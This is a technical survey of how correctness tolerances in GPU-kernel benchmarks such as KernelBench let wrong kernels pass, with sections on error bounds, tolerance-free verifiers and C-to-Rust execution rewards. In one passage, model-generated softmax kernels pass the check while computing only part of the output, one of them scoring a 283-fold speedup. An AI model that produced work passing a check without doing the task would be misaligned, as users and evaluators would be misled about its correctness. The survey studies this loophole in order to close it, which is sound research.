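### The allclose test

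Kernel benchmarks mostly rely on a PyTorch function called `allclose`. It accepts an output if every element satisfies

|candidate − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|.

The relative part, rtol, makes the allowance grow with the reference value, as rounding errors tend to do. Without it, an atol of 0.01 would require an exact match for numbers around 100,000,000, where adjacent fp32 numbers are 8 apart. The absolute part, atol, handles values near zero. If the reference is exactly 0, a purely relative test would reject a candidate that returns 10⁻⁹.

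With both set to 0.01, the test allows an error of 1.01 when the reference is 100 and 0.02 when it is 1. When the reference is 0.001, it allows about 0.01, which is ten times the value itself. (KernelBench's code passes the two outputs to the function in the opposite order, so the relative part scales with the candidate's value. At tolerances this small, the effect is negligible.)

In a blog post, drisspg (2025) describes the default tolerances for PyTorch's own tests as allowing only for rounding error. KernelBench's absolute tolerances are much looser.

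| Format | Unit roundoff | PyTorch default rtol | PyTorch default atol | KernelBench, both parts (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| fp16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| bf16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |

Papers report different tolerances for KernelBench because its code changed. In July 2025, *MultiKernelBench* (2025), a benchmark for several kinds of hardware, followed earlier work in setting both parts of the tolerance to 10⁻². In October, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *The FM Agent* that they had tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴. The code that Agarwal and colleagues quote in September 2026 sets the tolerance by number format, as in the table. An fp32 kernel that passed in 2025 may therefore have been tested with a tolerance 100 times looser than the current one.

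The tighter tolerance isn't right for every format either. Li, Wu and colleagues justify 10⁻⁴ by saying it matches the machine epsilon of fp16 (the gap between 1 and the next larger fp16 number), but that gap is about 10⁻³. Rounding an exact result near 1 to fp16 can shift it by almost 5 × 10⁻⁴, while their test allows only 2 × 10⁻⁴.

*MultiKernelBench* defends a tolerance of 10⁻² as allowing for kernels that gain speed by computing in bf16 or an 8-bit format. The specification should state whether a kernel may do that. A wide tolerance lets less precise arithmetic pass even if nobody decided that the task allows it.

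### A softmax that returns zeros

Softmax turns a row of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. KernelBench's problem 23 applies it to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the correct output's values are about 4,000 times smaller than the tolerance KernelBench applies to bf16. An array of zeros passes because it differs from the correct output by at most 4 × 10⁻⁶. It would also pass at KernelBench's fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ and at PyTorch's default atol of 10⁻⁵.

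Two of the generated kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' results passed the check because of this gap. One applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 elements. A row contains 384 chunks and each chunk sums to 1, so the row sums to 384 and every value is about 384 times too large. But the values are only about 0.001, well within 0.01 of the correct ones. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.741 times, and for two days Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result.

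This kernel does most of the required computation, but it would have failed at the fp32 tolerance of 10⁻⁴ because its errors are about 10⁻³. That tolerance is 100 times tighter than the one the kernel passed, yet it still accepts a kernel that does none of the computation.

The other kernel scored a 283-fold speedup but wrote only 0.3% of its output. Its rows each summed to 0.0026, as they would if the kernel had computed the first 1,024 values of each row correctly and left the other 392,192 at zero. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because such a speedup is physically impossible for an operation that spends most of its time moving data. Neither kernel triggered KernelBench's check for cheating, which looks for calls to existing library functions. Both came from ordinary sampling, with no training that rewarded passing the test.

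Of the benchmark's first 60 problems, four accept an array of zeros at bf16 and two of those also accept it at fp32.

| Problem | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at fp32 | Zeros pass at bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23, softmax | 4.02 × 10⁻⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 37, Frobenius norm | 3.98 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | Yes |
| 53, minimum | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | No | Yes |
| 39, L2 norm | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | No | Yes |

These problems have correct answers that depend on the input, unlike the three Level 2 problems whose references always output zero, but the comparator cannot distinguish those answers from zero.

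Checking whether a problem's largest correct value is below the tolerance finds only the problems where an output of all zeros passes. KernelBench's problem 90 asks for the running product along rows of 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. The first few products are well above the tolerance, so an array of zeros fails. But after fifty factors, the product is almost certainly far below 10⁻⁴. A kernel could compute the first fifty values of each row, fill in zeros for the other 32,718 and pass at either tolerance.

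The problem with small values was known as early as February 2025, when METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* described dropping every KernelBench task whose outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reasoned that rounding errors would probably dominate comparisons of such small values. Scaling Intelligence Lab says that METR's filters removed 43 tasks, for this and other reasons. For version 0.1 of the benchmark, the lab repaired many tasks so that their outputs would stay in a range that suits the tolerances. The release also enlarged many inputs to make the tasks run longer. Longer rows make softmax values smaller, so this change may have worked against the first.

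Agarwal and colleagues nearly made the same mistake in their own benchmark of kernels for recommendation systems. In the first draft, the largest correct output of one problem was 0.0125, 1.25 times the tolerance. After they rescaled the starting values, the largest output of every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance. Their other remedy is to measure errors relative to the size of the whole output.

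### When the reference is less accurate than the candidate

A tolerance can also reject a candidate because the reference has the larger rounding error. Suppose the task is to compute a + b − a for a = 1 and b = 0.003. A reference that rounds to bf16 after each step gets 1.003, rounds it to 1, subtracts 1 and returns 0. A candidate that keeps the intermediate sum in fp32 returns almost exactly 0.003. PyTorch's `allclose` rejects the candidate because its default tolerances allow a difference of only 1e-8 from a reference of 0.

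Shi found this in real code. RMSNorm is an operation that divides each row of numbers by its root mean square, and training also requires its gradient (how the result changes with each input). For one element of the gradient, the three calculations gave:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| 64-bit reference | 0.00146491 |
| Kernel from the Liger-Kernel library | 0.00146484 |
| PyTorch reference in bf16 | 0.0018158 |

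The kernel's output is within about 0.005% of the 64-bit value, while the PyTorch reference is 24% off. The two outputs differ by 0.00035, about nine times the difference of about 0.00004 that the default test allows here, so the test rejects the accurate kernel.

This was not rare. Shi ran correct kernels from three open-source libraries for training and running language models, and compared their outputs with PyTorch references in the same format. The last column covers Liger and Unsloth kernels on rows that are close to zero or nearly constant, which are hard to normalise.

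| Tolerance | Liger | Unsloth | vLLM | Difficult rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch defaults | 24.0% | 22.6% | 100% | 46.7% |
| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 42.3% | 23.9% |
| The library's own tests | 4.5% | 0% | 31.2% | 14.6% |

The percentages are false rejections. A looser tolerance reduces them for Liger and Unsloth, but it also lets faults through. Shi planted 124 small faults in the kernels, such as cutting off digits where the program should round. The tolerance of 0.01 caught 76 of them, missing more than a third, and still rejected 42% of the correct vLLM runs. The PyTorch defaults caught 59, none of them in vLLM, because a fault counted as caught only if the correct kernel passed on the same input.

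The obvious fix is to run the reference in a more precise format, as Shi's method does. A reference's precision can also depend on a setting unrelated to the task. PyTorch recommends a faster mode called TF32 for 32-bit matrix multiplication in networks that don't need full precision. TF32 keeps only 11 significant bits of each input, as fp16 does. If a benchmark's reference runs in this mode, a candidate that multiplies in full fp32 could fail a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ because it is more accurate than the reference.

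### Why one tolerance does not fit every input

Even with an accurate reference, the right tolerance would depend on the input. RMSNorm adds a small constant to the mean square before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. If a row's numbers are so small that their mean square is close to that constant, dividing by that root magnifies every rounding error in the calculation.

Shi simulated correct versions of the RMSNorm gradient kernel that add in different orders, and looked for the smallest tolerance that accepts them all. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, atol = rtol = 0.00625 was enough, but rows close to zero required 0.125, 20 times as much. The smaller tolerance therefore rejects correct kernels on rows close to zero, while the larger one accepts errors of more than 12% on ordinary inputs, where rounding accounts for less than a tenth of that.

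Tuning the tolerance carefully helps only on inputs like those in the tuning set. Shi chose tolerances that wrongly rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of inputs, then tested them on new kinds of input. The false rejection rate rose to 29% when the inputs varied in size by a factor of a million, and to 30% when every row had a large common offset. On very small inputs it fell to 0.1%, but only because atol was larger than the values themselves, as in the softmax problem.

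Choosing a tolerance is even harder for larger kernels. *MKEvolve* (2026) describes a system that builds kernels from separately generated parts. The paper tested fixed values of atol on the two main blocks of a transformer, the network behind most language models. For the attention block, 10⁻³ rejected every correct output and 10⁻² missed two of five bugs. For the feed-forward block, 10⁻² rejected every correct output and 10⁻¹ missed two of six bugs.

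The operations inside a block differ widely in how much error they produce, and a later operation can partly reduce the error of an earlier one. A test of the final output needs a tolerance loose enough for the noisiest operation, even if the bug is in a precise one. *MKEvolve* therefore argues for testing the parts separately.

### How tolerances changed in 11 libraries

Developers set most tolerances by hand and change them when a test fails. Shi searched the full histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries up to 1 October 2026 for changes to their test tolerances. A program found 247 candidate changes, of which 125 loosened a tolerance and 70 tightened one, including 13 that did both. The remaining 65 only replaced a fixed number with a formula.

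The program made mistakes, so Shi checked a random sample of 40 reports in each direction. An AI system produced the first labels, and a human author reviewed them all. Of the sampled reports, 35 of the loosenings and 25 of the tightenings were real. Applying those rates to the totals gives about 109 loosenings and 44 tightenings, or roughly 2.5 to 1. The ratio is approximate because the samples were small, but loosening clearly happens more often.

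Some of the resulting tolerances are too large to take seriously. One Liger test for a bf16 operation has an atol of 10,000. A vLLM test for Mamba2, a type of language model, set atol and rtol to 0.5 for most of its cases. If the correct value is 1, this accepts anything from 0 to 2. While those tolerances were in place, the Mamba2 code had a bug that read from the wrong place in memory and corrupted some outputs. The test missed it partly because of the tolerances, and partly because it compared only a small part of the output and left out one of the relevant settings. The developers who fixed the bug lowered the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01. A second bug in the same part of the code remained until a later release.

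Loosening a tolerance can be the right decision. In PyTorch's *raise tolerance for cspdarknet*, a developer explains that an image model began failing its accuracy check after another change made the compiler arrange its loops differently. Reordering the loops changes the order of addition, so one would expect a small numerical change.

PyTorch's *fix two accuracy regression* is more worrying. Two models had failed a nightly check, and the developer, unable to reproduce the failures or trace them to a particular change, raised the tolerance until the models passed. That may have been harmless, but nobody knew. Many loosenings in the 11 libraries may have a similar origin, since developers are held up by a failing test but not by one that is too loose.

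### Planted faults that a fixed test missed

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 24 kernels, 15 correct and 9 with a planted fault of a kind that language models are known to make. An `allclose` test with a fixed tolerance and one input size accepted all nine faulty kernels. Sarkar then compared each kernel with a 64-bit reference on 30 random inputs per number format, varying the input size and setting a separate absolute tolerance for each operation. This caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. The verdicts on these kernels and one added pair were the same on five GPU models.

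Some of the faults depend on the input size. One softmax kernel reads each row in blocks and fills the unused end of the last block with 0 instead of −∞. Since e⁰ is 1, each filler adds 1 to the row's total, which makes every output too small. The fault appears in rows of 3 numbers but has no effect in rows of 256, which fill their blocks exactly. The kernel failed 13 of the 30 random cases but none of the 10 that used only regular sizes, where no tolerance would have exposed the fault.

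Other faults change the output at almost any size. A kernel for GELU, which includes a multiplication by 0.5, left out that factor and returned twice the correct value. Sarkar blames loose tolerances for such cases, but atol and rtol would have to add up to at least 1 to accept a result of 2 when the correct value is 1. At KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01, the fault could pass only if every output were close to zero. The example is therefore better evidence about very loose tests than about KernelBench's current one.

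Sarkar planted the faults by hand rather than taking them from a model's output, so the experiment shows that this kind of test can miss them, but not how often models write them. In a companion paper, *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026), Sarkar argues for much tighter tolerances, in one case 2,184 times tighter than the hand-picked value.

### How a stricter tolerance flatters average speed

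Tightening the tolerance can make a benchmark's results look better. Zhang and colleagues scored the same kernels with tolerances of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴. The table gives the share of KernelBench's Level 1 problems solved and the average speedup over PyTorch on those problems.

| Model | Solved at 10⁻³ | Speedup at 10⁻³ | Solved at 10⁻⁴ | Speedup at 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 0.90 | 83% | 1.25 |
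| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.85 | 83% | 0.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0.58 | 80% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 0.46 | 71% | 0.85 |

Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ moves GPT-5.5's average from slower than PyTorch to 25% faster, although none of its kernels changed. The average covers only solved problems, and the stricter test removes problems with large sums, such as softmax and layer normalisation, where the generated kernels tend to be slow. If the other 83 results stayed the same, the 16 problems that GPT-5.5 lost had an average speedup of about 0.16, so those kernels took roughly six times as long as PyTorch. The stricter tolerance also moves Claude Opus 4.7 from behind Claude Sonnet 4.6 to ahead of it.

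Zhang and colleagues conclude that a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is too strict because correct kernels that add in a different order can exceed it. However, they miscalculate u = 2⁻²⁴ as about 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is 2⁻²³; the correct value is about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸. For a sum of a million terms, √n·u is therefore about 6 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so a single sum of that length would normally stay within the 10⁻⁴ tolerance.

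They also estimate that several sums in a row, combined with functions such as exponentials, can raise the error to 6 × 10⁻⁴. Half of that is still 3 × 10⁻⁴, so their conclusion could hold after the correction, but it now depends on the rougher part of the estimate. Some of the kernels that failed at 10⁻⁴ may also have had real faults.

The looser setting certainly accepts some wrong kernels. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review 453 fast kernels, and one model flagged eight that the other had passed. Zhang and colleagues attribute these to incorrect algebra in transposed convolutions (an operation that enlarges images), with errors that happened to stay within 10⁻³. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁴ might catch some of the eight, but it would not catch the hinge-loss kernel that used the wrong targets, because that kernel's typical error is 10⁻⁵.

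The distortion in the speed figures is easier to fix than the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues also report the share of all problems on which a model's kernel is correct and faster than PyTorch. A stricter test can never raise that share, because rejecting a slow kernel leaves it unchanged and rejecting a fast one lowers it.

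## Deriving a bound on numerical error

A hand-picked tolerance fails when it doesn't suit the size of the output or the amount of rounding in the computation. The simplest remedy is to measure the error relative to the output, and the most rigorous is to calculate how much error rounding could have caused in each element.

### Checks that scale with the output

After two faulty softmax kernels had passed KernelBench's check, Agarwal and colleagues tested every claimed speedup again with limits that don't depend on the size of the numbers. For the reference's output y and the candidate's output ŷ, they required

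‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02 and max |ŷ − y| / max |y| < 0.05.

The ratio on the left is the relative Frobenius error, which is the square root of the summed squared errors divided by the square root of the summed squared correct values. The ratio on the right is the largest error divided by the largest correct value.

If the candidate returns only zeros, then ŷ − y = −y and both ratios equal exactly 1, however small y is. The zeros that passed `allclose` on the softmax problem therefore fail by a wide margin. So does the kernel that applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 elements. Its values are about 384 times too large, so its relative error is about 383. (If the correct output is itself all zeros, as in the three faulty Level 2 problems, the ratios are undefined.)

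The Frobenius error can stay low when a mistake affects only a small part of the output. If one of the 4,096 softmax rows is all zeros and the others are correct, the ratio is about √(1/4,096), or 1.6%, which passes. The maximum ratio is about 1, which catches the fault. But both ratios miss errors in values that are small compared with the rest. On the running-product problem, a kernel that computes fifty values per row and fills the rest with zeros passes both checks, because the largest correct value is close to 1 and the omitted values are tiny.

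Dividing each error by that element's own correct value can give misleadingly large results when the correct value is near zero. Agarwal and colleagues once did this with 10⁻¹² as the smallest permitted divisor, and three correct convolutions appeared to have relative errors of 10¹¹. An error of 0.1 where the correct value is 0 is enough to produce that figure.

They also compared the share of the output that a kernel had written with the share of non-zero values in the reference's output. In addition, they checked invariants, properties that every correct output has. For example, each softmax row must sum to 1. The rows of the all-zero output sum to 0 and those of the chunked kernel's output sum to 384, so both fail this check, which doesn't use the reference.

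Checking the share of output written can't catch the chunked softmax kernel, which fills its whole output, although Agarwal and colleagues claim that any one of their proposed checks catches both of their faulty kernels. A wrong answer can also satisfy an invariant. A softmax kernel that returns 1/393,216 everywhere, regardless of input, has rows that sum to 1, but its relative Frobenius error on KernelBench's inputs would be about 28%. Many operations have no invariant this simple, and the limits of 0.02 and 0.05 are still hand-picked. They suit bf16, but an fp32 kernel whose every value is 1% too large would pass.

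### Calibrating a tolerance on correct runs

Sarkar sets tolerances from measurements. The method needs a kernel that is known to be correct, a 64-bit reference and a collection of test inputs, and it treats each operation and number format separately:

1. Run the correct kernel on every test input and record its largest absolute error on each.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these errors.
3. Multiply it by 1.5 and use the result as atol for every kernel that performs this operation.

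For softmax in fp16, this lowered the tolerance from 0.02 to about 0.00002. Sarkar applied the new tolerances to seven faulty kernels that each had a correct counterpart. Detection rose from 73.2% to 82.4% of 2,467 test runs. The largest gains were on softmax kernels that mishandle the end of a row, a fault that changes the output only slightly at most sizes. Detection of one such kernel in fp16 rose from 28% to 66%. False alarms on correct kernels rose from 0 to 20 in 1,882 runs.

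That low false alarm rate is weak evidence of how the tolerances would perform on new inputs, because Sarkar counted the alarms on the same runs used to set the tolerances and held none out. All the data also came from one GPU model, the RTX 3060. Shi later calibrated tolerances with the same rule and applied them to new runs of correct kernels. These tolerances rejected 32% of the runs for Liger, 31% for Unsloth and 41% for vLLM. Shi's PyTorch references used the kernels' own formats and were less accurate than Sarkar's references, but other versions of the experiment, including one with a 64-bit reference, still rejected between 23% and 54% of runs.

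Measurements in *MKEvolve* show why a tolerance calibrated on one set of inputs works badly on others. When correct fp32 code multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices of normally distributed numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the largest error was between 0.00020 and 0.00027. When the standard deviation was 10, the largest error was between 0.019 and 0.028. A tolerance calibrated on the smaller numbers would be about 0.0004, so every correct run on the larger numbers would fail.

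Shah and Shrestha point out that calibration also requires correct runs of the operation first. The resulting tolerance reflects the way one kernel adds its numbers, and another correct kernel may add them in an order that produces larger errors.

### Comparing intermediate results

*MKEvolve* compares results after every stage of a calculation because later operations can shrink an error. For each intermediate array, the tolerance is the largest error seen in 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. A candidate fails if its error at any stage exceeds the tolerance.

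The experiment planted five faults in an attention block and six in a feed-forward block, then ran each faulty version 20 times in bf16. The alternative check used a single fixed tolerance on the final output, set to the best usable power of ten.

| Planted fault | Runs caught from the final output | Runs caught by checking every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax that doesn't subtract the row's maximum first | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
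| LayerNorm that doesn't subtract the mean first | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Approximate GELU in place of the exact one | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Running total kept in bf16 (one such fault in each block) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Each of the other six faults | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Neither method rejected a correct run, but some of the gain comes from the calibrated tolerances rather than from checking intermediate stages. Subtracting the largest error of the correct version from the smallest error of the faulty one separates these two effects. If the difference is positive, some tolerance accepts every correct run and rejects every faulty one. For the LayerNorm fault, the difference at the final output is +0.059, so a better tolerance would have caught it in every run without any intermediate results. For the approximate GELU, it is −0.0022 at the final output but +0.016 straight after the GELU,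 so only the intermediate result can reliably expose the change.

A checker can test individual stages only if the candidate outputs each stage's result, and fast kernels often combine operations to avoid writing those results to memory. *MKEvolve* gets around this by splitting the task before a model writes any kernels. In fp32 the method gained almost nothing, catching 81 of 100 faulty attention runs instead of 80. It also rejected one in 20 correct feed-forward runs. The paper's main experiments still use a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ throughout.

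### Worst-case and probable rounding error

A bound derived from the arithmetic needs no trial runs. Matrix multiplication computes each output element as an inner product,

s = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + xₙyₙ.

Every multiplication and addition multiplies its exact result by 1 + ε, where |ε| ≤ u and u is the unit roundoff. Each product goes through one multiplication and at most n − 1 additions, so at most n of these factors affect it. Together they change it by a relative amount of at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is no more than nu/(1 − nu) if nu is below 1. Adding up the possible changes gives a bound on the error of the computed sum ŝ:

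|ŝ − s| ≤ nu/(1 − nu) × Σ|xᵢyᵢ|.

This bound holds for any order of addition. For n = 4,096 in fp32, where u = 2⁻²⁴, the product nu is 2⁻¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by 1 − nu hardly changes it.

The error can get that large only if nearly every rounding error is as large as possible and they all have the same sign. If the rounding errors are instead independent and average zero, they partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and their total typically grows as √n·u. For n = 4,096, √n·u is 64 × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻¹⁸, or about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 64 times smaller than nu.

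A usable bound must exceed this typical size by some factor λ. Shi uses a theorem by Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary, which states that the error stays below about λ√n·u × Σ|xᵢyᵢ| except with probability 2n·exp(−λ²/2), ignoring terms that are negligible here. To keep that probability to one in a million for n = 4,096, λ must be about 6.8, which makes the multiplier λ√n·u about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

These multipliers can be compared with the errors that *MKEvolve* measured in correct fp32 matrix multiplications, though its reference was also in fp32 and had its own rounding errors. The inputs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the average size of a product is 2/π, or about 0.64, and Σ|xᵢyᵢ| is about 2,600.

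| For n = 4,096 in fp32 | Multiple of Σ\|xᵢyᵢ\| | Error in one element |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.64 |
| Probabilistic bound, λ = 6.8 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.067 |
| Typical growth, √n·u | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 |
| Average of the largest errors measured | | 0.001 |

Suppose a kernel drops the last product from every sum. This changes each element by 0.64 on average, so many wrong elements would pass the worst-case bound, but most would fail the probabilistic one.

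Unlike rtol, both bounds allow for cancellation. If the products sum to 1 but their absolute values sum to 4,096, the worst-case bound permits an error of 1, and the probabilistic bound permits about 0.1.

Shah and Shrestha use a simpler rule of the same kind, with a tolerance of about 4ε√N times the scale of the data. If ε is 2⁻²³, the gap between 1 and the next fp32 number, the multiplier for 4,096 terms is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is close to the probabilistic bound above.

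### Carrying the bound through a whole kernel

Most kernels perform a chain of operations, and errors in each operation carry into the next. Shi built a tool, numoracle, that tracks these errors through the chain. It takes the test input, the kernel's output and a reference annotated with its rounding steps. For Liger's RMSNorm, the annotations specify that the kernel sums the squares in fp32, stores the normalised row in bf16, then multiplies it by the weights in fp32 and stores the result in bf16. They omit the order of addition because a correct kernel may add the squares in any order.

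The tool runs this reference in 64-bit arithmetic and adds an allowance for each rounding step as it goes. It ends with a value v and an error bound B for every output element, and the kernel's output o must satisfy

|o − v| ≤ B, where B = D + min(W, λR).

D covers errors that the tool bounds without using probability, such as the inaccuracy of a library's exponential function. W is the worst-case total of the other rounding errors, and R is their probable size, which grows with √n·u in a long sum. The tool increases λ with the number of outputs so that the chance of any false alarm in a call stays below one in a million under its error model. For a million outputs, λ is about 7.7.

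The tool also has to account for cases where one rounding error affects many values. Suppose a program rounds 1 + 3 × 2⁻⁹ to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds the results. The rounding error is 2⁻⁹ and enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent would give a bound of 1.42, and the tool would reject a correct program. numoracle tracks the shared error and gives a bound of 17.1.

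A final check uses the fact that the output format can represent only certain numbers. In bf16, 1.5 and 1.5078125 are neighbours. If the value before storage is within 0.0001 of 1.505, a correct kernel must round it up to 1.5078125. A faulty kernel that cuts off the extra digits stores 1.5. Its error of 0.005 is within the ordinary bound of about 0.006, but numoracle rejects the result because no value within 0.0001 of 1.505 rounds to 1.5.

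### How well numoracle works

Of the 124 faults that Shi planted in library kernels, numoracle caught 116, while four fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83. It raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs on either of two GPU models. Of those runs, 3,960 used the original kernels and 30,000 used harmless variants, such as kernels that split their sums differently.

Fixed tolerances did poorly even after Shi tried 400 ways of setting them. Those that rejected at most 1% of correct Liger runs in every group of inputs caught no more than 31 of Liger's 53 faults, compared with numoracle's 50. Tolerances chosen after seeing both the faults and the correct runs caught 52 faults on the main inputs, slightly more than numoracle, but rejected 70% of correct runs on rows that are hard to normalise.

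Three of the eight missed faults put the small constant in a normalisation formula in the wrong place. On ordinary rows, this changes the output by about one part in a million, which is too little to detect in bf16. On rows close to zero, the change is very large, and numoracle caught all three faults there. Finding these faults therefore requires test inputs with rows close to zero, not a tighter bound.

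The absence of false alarms is good evidence, but it can't confirm the one-in-a-million rate. A kernel that adds in a fixed order makes the same rounding errors every time it receives the same input, so the probability describes the error model and not repeated runs. The guarantee also rests on several assumptions:

- Rounding errors average zero, given the errors before them. This can fail on structured inputs, such as arrays of identical values. A stricter mode drops the assumption, but its bounds are 2.2 to 2.8 times wider for matrix multiplication in 8-bit and 4-bit formats.
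- The hardware and its mathematical functions are as accurate as the tool's settings for them. Shi found that matrix multiplication on both GPUs was biased towards zero, which suggests that the hardware cuts off digits, and moved the whole error of those sums into D. Each new GPU needs a calibration run of under a minute.
- Values stay within the range of their formats, and divisors stay away from zero.
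- The tool's own 64-bit calculations are accurate enough.

If numoracle can't establish that the values stay in range, it returns "inconclusive". This happened in 634 of 17,016 calls on each GPU when Shi used unusual inputs, and every one of those kernels was correct. A training reward has to assign this verdict a number, but counting it as a failure would reject correct kernels, and counting it as a pass could let faulty ones through. Since the range calculation depends on the reference and the input, a harness could find these inputs in advance and replace them.

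Somebody also has to write the annotations, and a mistake in them makes the check wrong. During development, one of Shi's references listed a product as fp32 although the kernel computed it in bf16, and numoracle rejected the correct kernel. For generated code, the annotations set how much precision a candidate may give up. A kernel that adds an unlisted bf16 rounding can fail even if its user would have accepted the result. Shi tested kernels from established libraries, so the detection and false alarm rates may differ for kernels written by a model.

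Checking the outputs of Liger's kernels takes between 5 and 14 milliseconds, plus roughly 11 milliseconds to prepare the reference. This is a short time in absolute terms, although the kernels themselves finish in less than 0.2 milliseconds.

### Conditions that need no tolerance

Some requirements don't involve a numerical difference. Shah and Shrestha built what they call a contract-grade verifier, a set of twelve tests that each check one property of a kernel. Some tests compare numbers within a derived tolerance, and others have a yes-or-no answer.

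One of the yes-or-no tests puts NaN and infinities at known positions in the input. The output must then have NaN and infinities in the same places as the reference's output, with the same signs. A ReLU kernel that returns x if x > 0 and 0 otherwise turns NaN into 0, because every comparison with NaN is false, while PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN. The test can also reveal which inputs an output depends on. A single NaN in the input makes a whole softmax row NaN, but the kernel that worked in chunks would turn only 1,024 of the 393,216 values into NaN.

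This was the most common failure in Shah and Shrestha's audit of 2,638 accepted kernels, affecting 868 of them. A second test runs each kernel on inputs of other shapes, and 420 kernels failed it. The audit also found 126 unstable kernels, which failed a third test that requires identical output on every run. Counting crashes and output memory that a later call could overwrite, 39.5% of the kernels failed at least one condition that involves no tolerance.

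Most of these kernels would have passed even with a tighter tolerance. Under KernelBench's older tolerances, 1,487 kernels passed its check but failed the verifier, and under the newer ones, 1,263 still did.

The 39.5% falls to 8.7% without the NaN test. Shah and Shrestha argue that each kernel is meant to replace a particular PyTorch module and should therefore handle NaN as that module does. Doing so also has practical value, because NaN often signals an error during training. They found two bugs in their own kernels because the NaN reached the output. But if a task covers only ordinary numbers, rejecting a kernel for how it handles NaN is a false rejection.

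The same question applies to shapes, since a task may call for a kernel that handles only one shape. No tolerance is needed to detect that a kernel rejects a new shape, but detecting wrong numbers at a new shape still requires a numerical comparison. The shape test also flagged one of Shah and Shrestha's own kernels, which didn't check that two sizes matched. They added the check to both the kernel and its reference. The test then no longer applied, because the verifier skips inputs that the reference rejects.

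They also examined by hand 31 kernels that the standard check had accepted and the verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be broken and 8 to have real faults whose importance depends on the tolerance. The other 7 were outside the scope of the tests. The sample is small and includes one kernel that the audit later excluded, but it suggests that the verifier's rejections still need some interpretation.

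None of the yes-or-no conditions can detect a formula that is consistently wrong. The GELU kernel that leaves out the factor of 0.5 returns twice the correct value for every ordinary input, but it preserves NaN, gives the same bytes on every run and works at any shape. Only comparing the values exposes the error, and for floating-point results that comparison needs a tolerance or a bound.

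## The C program as the reference in C-to-Rust translation

When a model translates a C program into Rust, the specification is usually the C program itself, so nobody has to guess what a vague task description meant. However, the C standard doesn't define the result of every operation, so on some inputs the reference has no correct behaviour to copy. C programs also contain bugs, and somebody has to decide whether the translation should keep them.

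### What the TRACTOR benchmark compares

TRACTOR is a C-to-Rust translation programme run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Okhravi and colleagues, who built its benchmark at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, count a translation as correct if its observable behaviour matches the C program's on every test. The behaviour the test harness can observe depends on whether the C code is an executable or a library.

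For an executable, each test supplies command-line arguments, environment variables and standard input. The harness compares the standard output, standard error and exit code. A test can also give a pattern instead of exact text, for instance to allow small differences in printed decimals. A newer test format also covers the files the program creates, changes or deletes. Without this, the harness could not distinguish a program that silently copies a file from one that does nothing and exits normally.

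A library has no output of its own because other programs call its functions, so the harness loads the compiled library, calls a function by name and compares the resulting state with the expected state. For example, a C function might remove the spaces from a string in place and return the new length. For `a b c`, it would return 3 and leave `abc` in memory. If the harness compared only return values, a translation that returned 3 without changing the string would pass.

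A translated library has to keep the C function names and argument types so that existing C programs can use it as a replacement. This requires some unsafe Rust, which allows operations the compiler can't check, such as reading through a raw pointer. A translator can restructure an executable's code freely because nothing outside the executable depends on its internals.

### A training reward based on the C program's outputs

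Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, use this kind of comparison as a reward. For each C function, a language model writes five test inputs, and the C function's outputs on them become the expected outputs. The execution reward for a Rust translation is

r_exec = −1 if the translation doesn't compile or passes no test, and otherwise the share of tests it passes.

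With five tests, the first pass raises r_exec from −1 to 0.2, and each further pass adds 0.2. The full reward is

r = 0.5 r_exec + 0.5 r_reason,

where r_reason is a second model's score for the translation and the reasoning that led to it.

The reasoning score also depends on the C function. To train the scoring model, Luo and colleagues searched through many chains of reasoning and tested the translation at the end of each. A translation earned +1 if it passed every test and −1 otherwise, and the scoring model learned to predict averages of these scores. An accidental result from the C function on one of the five inputs could therefore affect both parts of the reward.

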